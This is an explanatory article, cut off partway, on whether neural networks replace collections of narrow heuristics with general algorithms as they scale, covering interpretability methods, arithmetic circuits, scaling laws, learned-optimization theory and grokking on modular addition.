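# Whether neural networks replace bundles of heuristics with general algorithms as they grow and train longer

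## What counts as a heuristic, an algorithm and consolidation

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, which are set by training. Nobody writes down the procedure a trained network uses to reach its answers. A network that adds correctly may contain something like the method children learn at school. Or it may contain hundreds of narrow rules that each work only for some sums but together cover most of the sums people try. Researchers have found networks of both kinds. The difference matters because a collection of rules can pass a long test and then fail on inputs the test left out. Researchers have not settled whether networks move away from such collections as they get larger and train longer.

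### How training works

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron combines the numbers it receives from the previous layer and passes on a result. The strength of each connection between neurons is called a weight, and weights make up nearly all of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, the first layers of an image network may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. The network learns such features during training without anyone specifying them.

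Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For a language model, the loss on one token (a word or piece of a word) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. In one training step, a program runs the network on a batch of examples, works out for every parameter whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it:

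$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $w$ is a parameter, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the shift. Two networks that give the same outputs have the same loss, even if they compute those outputs differently.

Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can grade the attempt by checking the answer. Reinforcement learning often provides only one score for a whole attempt, whereas pretraining provides a correct answer at every token. It can also strengthen only behavior that the model already produces occasionally.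 Developers use reinforcement learning to train models that write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that the model reads back as input before it answers.

Average loss falls in a regular way as training runs get bigger. Scaling laws describe this regularity, and *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) sums up their lesson: performance improves when model size, data and computation grow in balance, and not through added parameters alone. The relation is usually a power law,

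$$L = aN^{-\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the part of the loss that better models can remove, $N$ is for instance the number of parameters, and $a$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Take $\alpha = 0.1$ as an illustration. A model ten times larger then has 0.79 times the loss, and a further tenfold increase multiplies the loss by 0.79 again. On logarithmic axes the curve is a straight line. Such a smooth average can hide abrupt changes in single skills, and one hypothesis treats it as the sum of many small quanta, each of which a network has either learned or not.

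### How researchers look inside a network

Most of the relevant work concerns transformers, the design behind today's language models. In a transformer, attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and feed-forward blocks process the information at each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) defines a circuit as a subset of these components that interact to solve a task. To find a circuit, researchers work with activations, the numbers that the components produce for a given input.

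A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a fact from a network's activations. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Llama3-8B prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and trained a probe at each layer and position to recover the answer. The probes succeeded only at the last position, from layer 16 onward. This shows that the activations there contain the answer in an easily readable form, but not that the rest of the network uses it.

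To test what a component does, researchers have to intervene, for example by ablation, which removes the component's activity and leaves the rest of the network running. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) studies a small transformer that adds numbers, in which one attention head appeared to bring information about the previous column into the current one. With that head removed, every answer was either right or off by one, as expected if the head delivered the carry. In a version for four-digit numbers, removing the feed-forward blocks caused an error in every digit that needed a carried 1, and adding the 1 by hand corrected all of those digits.

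Activation patching overwrites some of a model's activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used questions that take two steps, such as one leading from *The Lion King* to its hero Simba and from Simba to Scar. When Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the simpler question of who the film's main character is into the run on the two-step question, the model answered "Simba" instead of "Scar". Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never changed an answer in this way.

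Faithfulness measures how much of a network's performance a proposed circuit keeps when researchers ablate everything outside it. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) kept 48 of the 152 nodes in a five-digit adding network and replaced the activity of each of the others with its average. The network retained 94% of its accuracy, compared with none when they kept a random set of 48 nodes. In a harsher test, they replaced the other nodes' activity with activations from other inputs, and the same circuit retained 62%. Miller and colleagues argued in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) that faithfulness scores depend on the ablation method, so a score means little unless the method is stated.

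### Adding by table, by rules and by carrying

A network could add two numbers, such as 87 and 71, by looking up the answer in a table with one entry for each pair. For numbers from 0 to 99, the table would need 10,000 entries, and the network couldn't add any pair missing from it.

It could also combine rules. Both numbers are odd, so the answer is even. Both are fairly large, so the answer lies between 150 and 180. Together, these rules leave 16 candidates. A rule that the answer ends in 8 reduces them to 158, 168 and 178, and a rule that the answer lies between 155 and 164 leaves only 158. Inside a network, each rule would raise the scores of the answers that fit it, and the answer with the highest total would win. Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron in Llama3-8B that responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180.

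The network could instead carry digits. Quirke and colleagues worked out a version of this that runs from left to right, the order in which language models write. It labels each pair of digits as producing a carry (sum of 10 or more), not producing one (8 or less), or uncertain (exactly 9). An uncertain pair takes the label of the pair to its right. In 555 + 446, the hundreds and tens are uncertain and the units produce a carry, so all three columns do, and the answer is 1001.

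A heuristic is a narrow rule that responds to some pattern in the input and is right on only part of the task. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) defines a heuristic for choosing the larger of two quantities as a rule that disagrees with the correct rule on at least one input. "Pick the larger numeral" is a heuristic because it gives the wrong answer for 110 cm and 1.2 m. "Pick the larger unit" gets that case right but fails on 300 cm and 2 m. A general algorithm is one procedure for all inputs of the task that also gives right answers on inputs unlike those in training.

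Sasaki and colleagues then tested which account better predicts models' behavior on close comparisons, where models make most of their errors. For metric lengths in the model Qwen3-4B-Base, the true difference between the quantities explained about 2% of the variation in the model's preference. Two crude cues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%. When the quantities are far apart, the cues mostly agree with each other and with the truth, and accuracy is high.

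### A difference of degree

A bundle of heuristics can give the right answer to every problem within a limited range. Suppose a network adds numbers using ten rules for the last digit of the sum and twenty for its size (0 to 9, 10 to 19, up to 190 to 199), and each rule detects its pattern exactly. Those thirty rules give the correct answer to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so testing the network's answers on these sums could not distinguish it from a network that carries digits. The two would differ on 150 + 120, because no size rule covers 270.

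| Digits per number | Entries in a full table | Last-digit and size rules | Digit sums needed for carrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 30 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 210 | 100 |
| 5 | 10,000,000,000 | 20,010 | 100 |

Each extra digit makes the table a hundred times larger and the set of rules roughly ten times larger, but does not change the carrying procedure. Carrying still needs a small table of the 100 sums of single digits. On the narrowest range, it is not the shortest method by this crude count, which ignores the work of detecting each pattern.

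Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, turns the same idea into a definition. A program $P$ has a succinct algorithm if it implements some description $A$ that is much shorter than $P$, meaning that $\text{size}(A) \le f(\text{size}(P))$, where $f$ grows more slowly than its argument. The choice of $f$ sets how much compression is required, so having an algorithm is a matter of degree. Seiller also shows that the share of programs with any such description tends to zero as programs get longer. The theorem doesn't settle whether trained networks contain succinct algorithms, because training does not pick parameters at random, but it does mean that a compact procedure inside a large network needs an explanation.

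Real networks fall in between. The one-layer network in Quirke and Barez's *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) adds digits, passes carries and answers about 99% of questions correctly. But for 555 + 446 it gives 0901 instead of 1001, which is the answer you get if each column checks for a carry only from the pair directly to its right and misses one that arrives from further away. The network applies the same procedure to every input, but by the standard of Sasaki and colleagues that procedure is still a heuristic. The later networks of Quirke and colleagues, with two or three layers, mostly exceed 99.999% accuracy. They have about ten million parameters, too few to store a full table of answers to the ten billion possible five-digit questions. They could still be using a set of rules, so the evidence that they carry comes from ablation and patching experiments. Even these networks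 are general only within limits, since each works with numbers of a set length.

Sasaki and colleagues note that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model, and that their methods cannot rule out an exact computation alongside the cues they found.

### Signs of consolidation

Consolidation means that fewer, more widely used mechanisms replace or absorb many heuristics. Accumulation means that new mechanisms join the old ones, which keep working. Three kinds of evidence can help distinguish the two, but they may conflict: replacement of old mechanisms, use of one mechanism across contexts, and correct answers outside the training range.

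If a network replaces its old rules, it should depend on them early in training and stop depending on them later. Ablation at successive checkpoints can test this, but the test can err in both directions. Ferrando and colleagues point out that later components sometimes compensate for a missing one, so unchanged accuracy does not prove that the old mechanism has gone. Ablation can also make neurons seem to hold a mechanism that they don't, as in an example from Yavuz's work. On questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut a small model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but replacing their values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The neurons' activity barely varied from question to question, so zeroing them had removed a constant background signal that the answer depended on. Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information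 about a particular city.

A mechanism is shared if it serves many contexts. Counting the parts that circuits from different contexts have in common is an unreliable test of sharing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a single copying task, varying only how common the words were. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but each worked on the other's inputs, and in all but the smallest model a core common to most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt under one cue and to answer from a memorized mapping under another, and the tests found two mechanisms. A common part also doesn't necessarily mean a common computation. In the networks that Quirke and colleagues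 trained on both addition and subtraction, single nodes compute quantities for both operations in parallel.

Correct answers outside the training range are the easiest sign to look for, since checking them doesn't require looking inside the network, but the result depends heavily on the choice of questions. In addition, an incoming carry passes through a column whose digits sum to nine. Two random digits do so one time in ten, so a carry passes through four given consecutive columns in fewer than one random question in 10,000. Failing all such questions would barely lower a network's score on a test of random sums. The informative inputs are those on which the rules and the algorithm give different answers, such as long carries, longer numbers, or lengths that are nearly equal.

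A circuit that passes every test may still not be the only explanation of a network's behavior. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) studied networks small enough to check every candidate and found that several circuits could reproduce the same behavior perfectly, and that several different algorithms could match the same network's internal computation. A claim that a network has "the" general algorithm is therefore safer when evidence from inside the network and answers on unfamiliar inputs both support it.

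### What "more" can mean

The claim that networks consolidate with "more" training or scale combines changes that could have different effects. One is an increase in model size, which makes room for a general circuit but also for more rules. Because a small and a large model are separate networks, comparing them can show more sharing in the large one but cannot show a rule disappearing.

Giving a network more data or more training steps is a different change from making it larger, and the amount of data and the number of steps can vary independently. A network may see new examples at every step, as the networks Quirke and colleagues trained to add did, or go over a fixed set many times. Grokking is a jump in accuracy on unseen examples long after a network has fitted its training examples, so it can occur only when the training set is fixed.

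Longer reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model and the mechanisms it already has, so a higher score afterwards may come from a new mechanism or from more frequent use of an old one. Letting a finished model write a longer chain of thought, by contrast, changes no parameters. This distinction matters more now because model size alone accounts for less of the recent improvement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation at the time of use.

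Developers who follow the scaling laws give larger models more data, so models in the same family usually differ in both size and training data. Quirke and colleagues also changed both in their adding networks. They used more layers than the one-layer network had, and they enriched the training data with the long carries that early models got wrong. We can't tell from the jump from 99% to 99.999% alone how much each change contributed.

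## Why theorists expect one outcome or the other

Whatever the task, a neural network has a fixed number of parameters, trains on varied examples, and changes only slightly at each step. These features lead some theorists to expect one general algorithm to replace the network's heuristics as training goes on, and others to expect the network to keep adding heuristics.

### Limited space and simple functions

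One argument for consolidation is that a procedure covering many questions takes up fewer parameters than many separate rules, which leaves room for other things. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argues that getting the best performance out of a model of a given size therefore favors compressed solutions. But on a fixed task, this pressure weakens as models grow, because a larger model has more room for separate rules. Parameters stay scarce only if the task or the data grow too.

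Another argument is that neural networks tend to compute simple functions even before training. A yes-or-no function of seven yes-or-no inputs gives one answer for each of 128 possible inputs, so there are $2^{128}$ such functions, and nearly all of them have no description much shorter than the list of answers. Yet networks with randomly set parameters tend to compute simple ones. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) recounts experiments on such networks by Valle-Pérez and colleagues, who argued that the same bias explains why trained networks do well on new data. Real-world data usually have structure, so a simple function that fits the training examples is likely to fit other examples too.

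A complicated mechanism can compute a simple function. For numbers up to 99, the thirty addition rules compute the same function as the carrying algorithm, so a bias toward simple functions can't favor one over the other.

### Varied tasks and learned search

Hubinger and colleagues ask when training will produce an optimizer, which they define as a system that searches possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Search is a general algorithm because it works out an answer for each new situation. The alternative they consider is a network of finely tuned heuristics.

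Their toy model has $N$ situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can apply $P$ bits of optimization, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidates. Building a search procedure that applies $x$ bits of its own costs $f(x)$. The remaining $P - f(x)$ bits go into tuning stored responses and have to be divided among the situations, whereas the search works at full strength on whichever situation comes up. Each situation therefore gets

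$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits in total, and the model assumes that training settles on the $x$ that makes this largest. Hubinger and colleagues leave $f$ open. With $P = 10{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$, chosen here only for illustration, the result looks like this:

| Situations | Bits from search | Bits from stored tuning | Total per situation | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4,999.5 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
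| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With two situations, search is hardly worth building. With a thousand, it does all the work.

Much of this follows from the assumption that no two situations share a policy, but real heuristics are often partly shared across situations. For example, the rule that two odd numbers have an even sum helps with a quarter of all additions. A set of such rules wouldn't become sparse as fast as the model implies. Hubinger and colleagues call many of their simplifying assumptions questionable.

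Some theorists also argue that a network may not need varied training data to learn a general algorithm. The list of turns through one long maze can be longer than the description of a method for solving any maze. If training favors short descriptions strongly enough, a network trained on a single maze might learn to solve any maze.

Other considerations in the same paper favor heuristics. Simple rules are enough for some tasks, such as playing tic-tac-toe perfectly. Search also takes time to run, so a network that must answer within a fixed number of steps does better with responses worked out in advance. In 2019, when developers used vastly more computation to train most models than to run them, Hubinger and colleagues expected training to usually produce heuristics. Storing intermediate results makes the limit on steps less restrictive, and in principle even very simple predictors can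 carry out any algorithm if they write out its steps. By this argument, the recent growth in computation used to run models should favor search.

Leading chess and Go programs have combined a hand-written tree search with learned heuristics that guide it. A general algorithm can therefore use heuristics without replacing them.

### Training as a search for programs

*Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026), a forum essay, makes the broadest case for consolidation. It starts from Solomonoff induction, an idealized learning method from the 1960s that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. In the usual version, a program of $\ell$ bits starts with a weight of about $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit roughly halves the weight. No computer can carry out the method exactly. The essay proposes that deep learning gets similar results by other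 means, and that it succeeds because training finds compact procedures built from reusable parts.

One piece of evidence is the image network InceptionV1, in which researchers found a neuron that responds to dog heads and takes its input from neurons for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The network uses the same edge detectors for faces, wheels and buildings. Another is a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which a network that generalized well on real labels could also memorize the same pictures with random labels. The network had the capacity to memorize in both cases, so something other than capacity must explain why it found a general solution when one existed.

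The author concedes that such clear cases are rare and could be exceptions, but argues that researchers may be looking at the wrong level. A team that studied an old game console's processor one transistor at a time would see a mess, even though the chip runs programs. This is a fair reason not to count messy networks as evidence against the view, but it doesn't make them evidence for it.

In the comments, one reader argued that the claim should be about simple functions, because a lookup table and an algorithm that give the same answers generalize equally well. The author replied that the mechanism still matters during training, since two networks with identical outputs can have different gradients and so change differently at the next training step. By the same reasoning, further training could change the thirty rules and the carrying procedure in different ways.

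A more serious objection is that gradient descent can miss a compact solution. Another commenter recalled an experiment in which a network had to classify several simple images and report whether the number of positive answers was odd. Learning stalled at about four images, but the network could handle up to 20 when it also received the correct answer for each image. The author agreed and added an example from cryptography. A short program can generate numbers that look random, but no efficient learner can recover the program from its output. What a network learns early can also affect what it can learn later. A third commenter, with a background in program synthesis, expected "a simple-ish solution but not the simplest".

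### Small gains and rare cases

Networks may accumulate heuristics because each training step adjusts the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss now. A rule that helps with 1% of the examples lowers the loss a little as soon as it begins to form, but half of a circuit for carrying digits in addition may not lower it at all. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem reachability: training can find an algorithm only if performance improves more or less steadily along the way, and a learned optimizer may need many of its parts in place before it helps.

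Heuristics that already work weaken the training signal for learning a general algorithm. If the network gives probability $p$ to the right answer, its loss is $-\log p$, and the gradient pushes up that answer's score with a strength of $1 - p$. That strength is 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9 and 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999. So once the heuristics handle the training examples, those examples put almost no pressure on the network to learn something better. Replacing the heuristics then requires another source of pressure, such as new examples on which they fail, or a penalty on large weights, which favors a circuit that produces the same outputs with smaller weights.

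The long tail of rare cases is another reason to expect networks to keep accumulating special-purpose knowledge. A network can't use a general procedure to work out from other facts that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so it has to store this, along with a huge number of names, idioms and exceptions, most of which come up rarely. A larger model trained on more text can store more of them, and the quantization hypothesis uses this idea to explain scaling laws. The argument is strong for facts but much weaker for addition, where the general procedure also handles rare long carries. A network could therefore keep accumulating facts while replacing its arithmetic heuristics with a general algorithm.

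*Unraveling Syntax* (2025) trained small transformers on artificial languages whose grammars contain smaller grammars. The loss fell on all the smaller grammars in parallel, whereas children master simple structures first. This counts against a strict sequence from easy to hard, which we might expect if networks simply added one rule after another. However, we can't tell from the loss alone whether one mechanism or many produced the improvement.

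### The claim that heuristics are all there is

The forum writer Sodium (2024) deliberately defended a strong version of the accumulation view in *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*. Sodium defined a heuristic as a local, simple and interpretable function learned from the training data, such as a lookup from the Eiffel Tower to Paris. On this view, each layer contains many heuristics, later layers use their outputs, and networks generalize by combining them in ways that didn't occur in training. Sodium claimed that this is a useful way to describe everything a network computes, including any search or planning. Sodium also argued, less confidently, that learning and combining more heuristics is enough to reach artificial general intelligence.

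Sodium later added Nikankin and colleagues' work on arithmetic as evidence for heuristics, since it found them in the task where an algorithm seemed most likely. In the same update, Sodium accepted that a network would probably learn a general algorithm in the limit, but argued that AI could transform society well before then. Sodium also warned that researchers find simple rules more easily than complex structures, so the published evidence probably overstates how common simple rules are.

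A commenter objected that no evidence could disprove the hypothesis, because any computation breaks down into small functions if the bag of heuristics is large enough. The commenter added that a computer made of understandable logic gates is still hard to understand as a whole. Sodium, who had already named this as the hypothesis's biggest weakness, replied that a list of heuristics, perhaps a thousand to a million for one run of the network, should at least be easier to understand than the raw network, especially with help from language models. The commenter suggested limits that would make the hypothesis testable, for example that each heuristic depends on fewer than five others below it and serves fewer than five purposes. Sodium preferred to wait for more experiments and granted that the hypothesis didn't yet make many concrete predictions.

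Another commenter brought up a study of GPT-4 on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 turns "stay" into "fgnl". The model did unusually well on shifts of 13, the most common kind in its training data, as a collection of heuristics would. But it also did better on small shifts than on large ones, which suggested to the commenter that it was stepping through the alphabet one letter at a time. Sodium replied that heuristics could explain this too, if one turned a into b, another turned b into c, and other parts of the network chained them together.

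By then the two were describing nearly the same mechanism. Separate tables for the 25 shifts would need 650 entries in total. A table for moving one place needs only 26, and a network that can apply it any number of times has a general algorithm, even though every entry is a heuristic in Sodium's sense. Experiments can determine whether the network reuses the same small table for every shift and how many times it can apply the table before it fails.

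### Rules joined by AND and by OR

To make this more precise, Vaintrob (2025), in *My January alignment theory Nanowrimo*, treats a language model as a grammar, a device that accepts some strings and rejects others. He distinguishes two ways of building a large grammar from small ones, which are joining them by AND and joining them by OR. The spelling rules "q must be followed by u" and "i before e except after c" are joined by AND, because a string has to satisfy both. The string "quie" passes, while "qie" breaks the first rule and "ei" breaks the second. A grammar that accepts any sentence in English or French joins two smaller grammars by OR.

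Vaintrob expects an algorithm to generalize better the less it depends on OR. Rules joined by AND apply to every string, including new ones, whereas each grammar joined by OR covers only its own share of the strings. Memorization is the extreme case of relying on OR, in which every training sentence is its own grammar and nothing carries over to the next sentence.

The thirty addition rules are combined using both AND and OR. Every answer must satisfy a last-digit rule AND a size rule, which is why the network can add pairs it has never seen. But the twenty size rules are joined by OR, and each covers only its own range of ten, so the rules fail for answers beyond the last range.

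Researchers can't tell whether a network combines two circuits with AND or OR just from the fact that it adds their scores. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and adding scores multiplies probabilities. If two rules each make a bad token a hundred times less likely, a token that breaks both becomes ten thousand times less likely, so adding the scores works as AND. Yet Vaintrob shows that adding the scores of a Russian grammar and an English one can work as OR. Each grammar gives every token in the other's alphabet the same tiny probability, and this constant penalty cancels out when the model compares tokens.

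### What depends on the answer

Theories of idealized agents usually assume that an agent has a single utility function and picks the action with the highest expected utility. If training consolidates a network's behavior into a search for outcomes that meet one objective, such theories may predict what it does in unfamiliar situations. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and in mazes with blue doors it would competently pursue whichever it had learned to seek. A collection of heuristics might head for doors in some mazes and red things in others, with no single goal behind both. Rohin Shah, whom Sodium quotes, took a position in between. He expected heuristics to become more general as AI systems grow more powerful but never to separate naturally into an objective, a world model and search.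 Hubinger and colleagues also leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective, so evidence of a general algorithm for one task wouldn't by itself show that a network is the kind of agent these theories describe.

### What each side predicts

| Sign | Consolidation | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Ablating the early rules does less and less damage as training continues | Ablating them still causes errors on the inputs they cover |
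| Sharing | In larger models, one mechanism serves more contexts | Larger models have more mechanisms, many of them for rarer contexts |
| Answers outside the training range | The network gets inputs right where the old rules would fail | Errors remain on those inputs until training covers them |

Better average performance is consistent with both views. A network that stores facts separately but uses one procedure for arithmetic would fit one view on facts and the other on arithmetic. The two views disagree most clearly about tasks with a short general solution, because the long tail of rare cases in those tasks doesn't require separate rules.

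## Modular addition: a general circuit replaces memorization

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, the modulus. A 12-hour clock uses a modulus of 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock it shows 1. With a modulus of 113 there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, few enough for a small network to memorize many of them and for researchers to check them all. On this task, small networks often memorize their training examples first and then replace the memorized answers with a general circuit. Researchers have tracked this change by examining the networks' internal computations.

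### The discovery of grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of tables for modular addition, division and other operations. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the symbols showed that 6 comes after 5. One run used division modulo 97, where x divided by y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. The network trained on half of the table and answered nearly all of that half correctly within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it improved very little until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to become nearly perfect. Power and colleagues called this late jump grokking.

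The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. For one operation, when the training set held 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40–50%. With much larger training sets, accuracy on training and unseen questions rose almost together. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training. On some operations, the networks never generalized within the training budget. For $x^3 + xy^2 + y$, they only memorized, even with 95% of the table.

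### Addition by angles

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the circuit a network had after grokking. Their main network was a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the possible sums modulo 113, about 3,830 examples. It generalized after roughly 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set).

The circuit treats numbers as angles. On a clock face, each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. They add up to 390°, which points in the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock. Because directions repeat every 360°, the summed angle points to the remainder after division by 12, with no separate step needed to compute it.

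The network uses several circles at once. On a circle with frequency $k$, the numbers from 0 to 112 go around $k$ times, so each number is $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ further along than the last. The main network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each of them, the computation has three steps:

1. The network turns the inputs into two angles, $u = w_k a$ and $v = w_k b$, and looks up the cosine and sine of each, which give the positions of the inputs on the circle.
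2. The attention heads and the feed-forward block multiply these values and combine the products to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using two standard identities:

$$\cos(u+v) = \cos u \cos v - \sin u \sin v$$

$$\sin(u+v) = \sin u \cos v + \cos u \sin v$$

3. The output weights compare the result with every candidate answer $c$ and add up the five circles:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

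A cosine has its highest value, 1, when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. Every circle therefore gives the right answer a full point. Take 100 + 50 = 150, which leaves a remainder of 37. Weighting the five circles equally, which is roughly what the network does, gives these scores:

| Candidate | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
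| 36 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 29 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 21 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

One circle alone would be unreliable. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 29 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.99. With all five circles, no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

Ablation supports this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output raised the loss considerably, and keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each.

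The circuit is general in that it works for pairs of numbers the network never saw together. It is still narrow, because the network has no entry for the number 113 and can't switch to another modulus. The network also still relies on a small table. Ten values for each of 113 numbers make 1,130 entries, compared with 12,769 for a full table of answers.

### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

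Accuracy on unseen sums shows when the jump happens but not what leads up to it. Nanda and colleagues therefore tracked two other measures over training, both based on the frequencies that the finished network used. Restricted loss is the loss with only those frequencies kept in the output, so it falls as the general circuit improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples with those frequencies removed, so it shows how well the network does without the general circuit.

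| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the loss on both training and unseen sums hardly changes, but the network gradually shifts from memory to the angle circuit to answer the training examples. It still gets unseen sums wrong because the memorizing parts add noise to the scores for those sums. The sudden improvement on unseen sums comes when training removes the memorizing parts, after the angle circuit has formed.

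This is direct evidence of replacement, because the network comes to need the angle circuit only later in training. However, calculating the two measures requires knowing which frequencies the network will end up using, so Nanda and colleagues could use them to explain a jump only after it happened. They had no general way to predict when one would occur.

### Why the general circuit wins

Once a network has memorized answers that work, the training signal is weak. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, weight decay pushed the network to replace those answers with the angle circuit. Without weight decay or another suitable constraint, the network kept its memorized answers and showed no sign of forming the circuit.

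Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the switch as a competition between two circuits. With weight decay, training in effect minimizes

$$L + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss, $\alpha$ is the strength of the weight decay, and $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. Even at 100% training accuracy, $L$ falls further if the right answers get higher scores, but higher scores usually require larger weights. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores with a small parameter norm. If the general circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one, training can lower the total by strengthening the first and weakening the second, although the training answers stay the same.

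For grokking to occur, the general circuit must also be slower to learn, so that memorization comes first. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation where training could adjust the strengths of two ready-made circuits. When both circuits could grow equally fast, the delay before generalization disappeared. When the general circuit was less efficient than the memorizing one, it never took over.

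The general circuit should be less efficient than memorization below some critical dataset size. A memorizing circuit has to store something for each new example, so the norm it needs grows with the training set, while the angle circuit already handles new examples. To test this, the team trained some networks on random answers, which they could only memorize, and others on enough real sums that nearly all of their output came from the angle circuit. The norm needed for a given score rose with the number of examples in the memorizing networks but stayed flat in the others, although their norms varied a good deal between random starts.

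### Reversing the switch

Varma and colleagues also predicted that a network that has learned the general circuit should go back to memorizing if it continues training on a small enough part of its data. They trained networks on the full table until the networks answered everything correctly, then continued training them on a subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the remaining sums fell from 100% to nearly zero, an effect they called ungrokking. The subset size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of the weight decay, as they had predicted.

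Near the critical training-set size, some networks ended up with a mixture of memorization and the general circuit. In 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training examples, at least six finished with middling accuracy on unseen sums. Another run stayed at about 55% for ten million epochs and then rose to 100%.

In these experiments, the general circuit lasted only as long as the training data made it the more efficient solution. This is a reason to doubt that a general algorithm learned from broad data would always survive long training on a narrow dataset, although results from a one-layer network don't show how much narrowing a large model would tolerate.

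The critical size also depends on a network's training history. Networks that had already generalized reached about 70% accuracy with 800–1,000 examples, while one trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach similar accuracy. Varma and colleagues concede that a single critical size is an oversimplification.

Their explanation has a larger gap, because Power and colleagues' million-step run used no weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect, but haven't shown, that gradient descent has a weaker built-in tendency in the same direction, which would explain why grokking without weight decay is slower and harder to produce.

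The theory also assumes that there is nothing between memorizing single answers and solving the whole task, which is where most heuristics fall. A rule that covers a tenth of all inputs needs no extra storage for new examples among them, so it may be nearly as efficient as a general algorithm on those inputs. Varma and colleagues expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits with widely varying efficiencies and learning speeds. Modular addition shows that training can replace the narrowest possible rules, but it's weaker evidence that training can replace broader ones.

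### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

Networks can solve modular addition in different ways. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the method of adding angles the "clock" and describes a second method, the "pizza". The study used a modulus of 59 and compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was constant. The clock has to multiply values that depend on the two inputs, which attention makes easy. The network with constant attention instead averaged the two points that represent the inputs on a circle.

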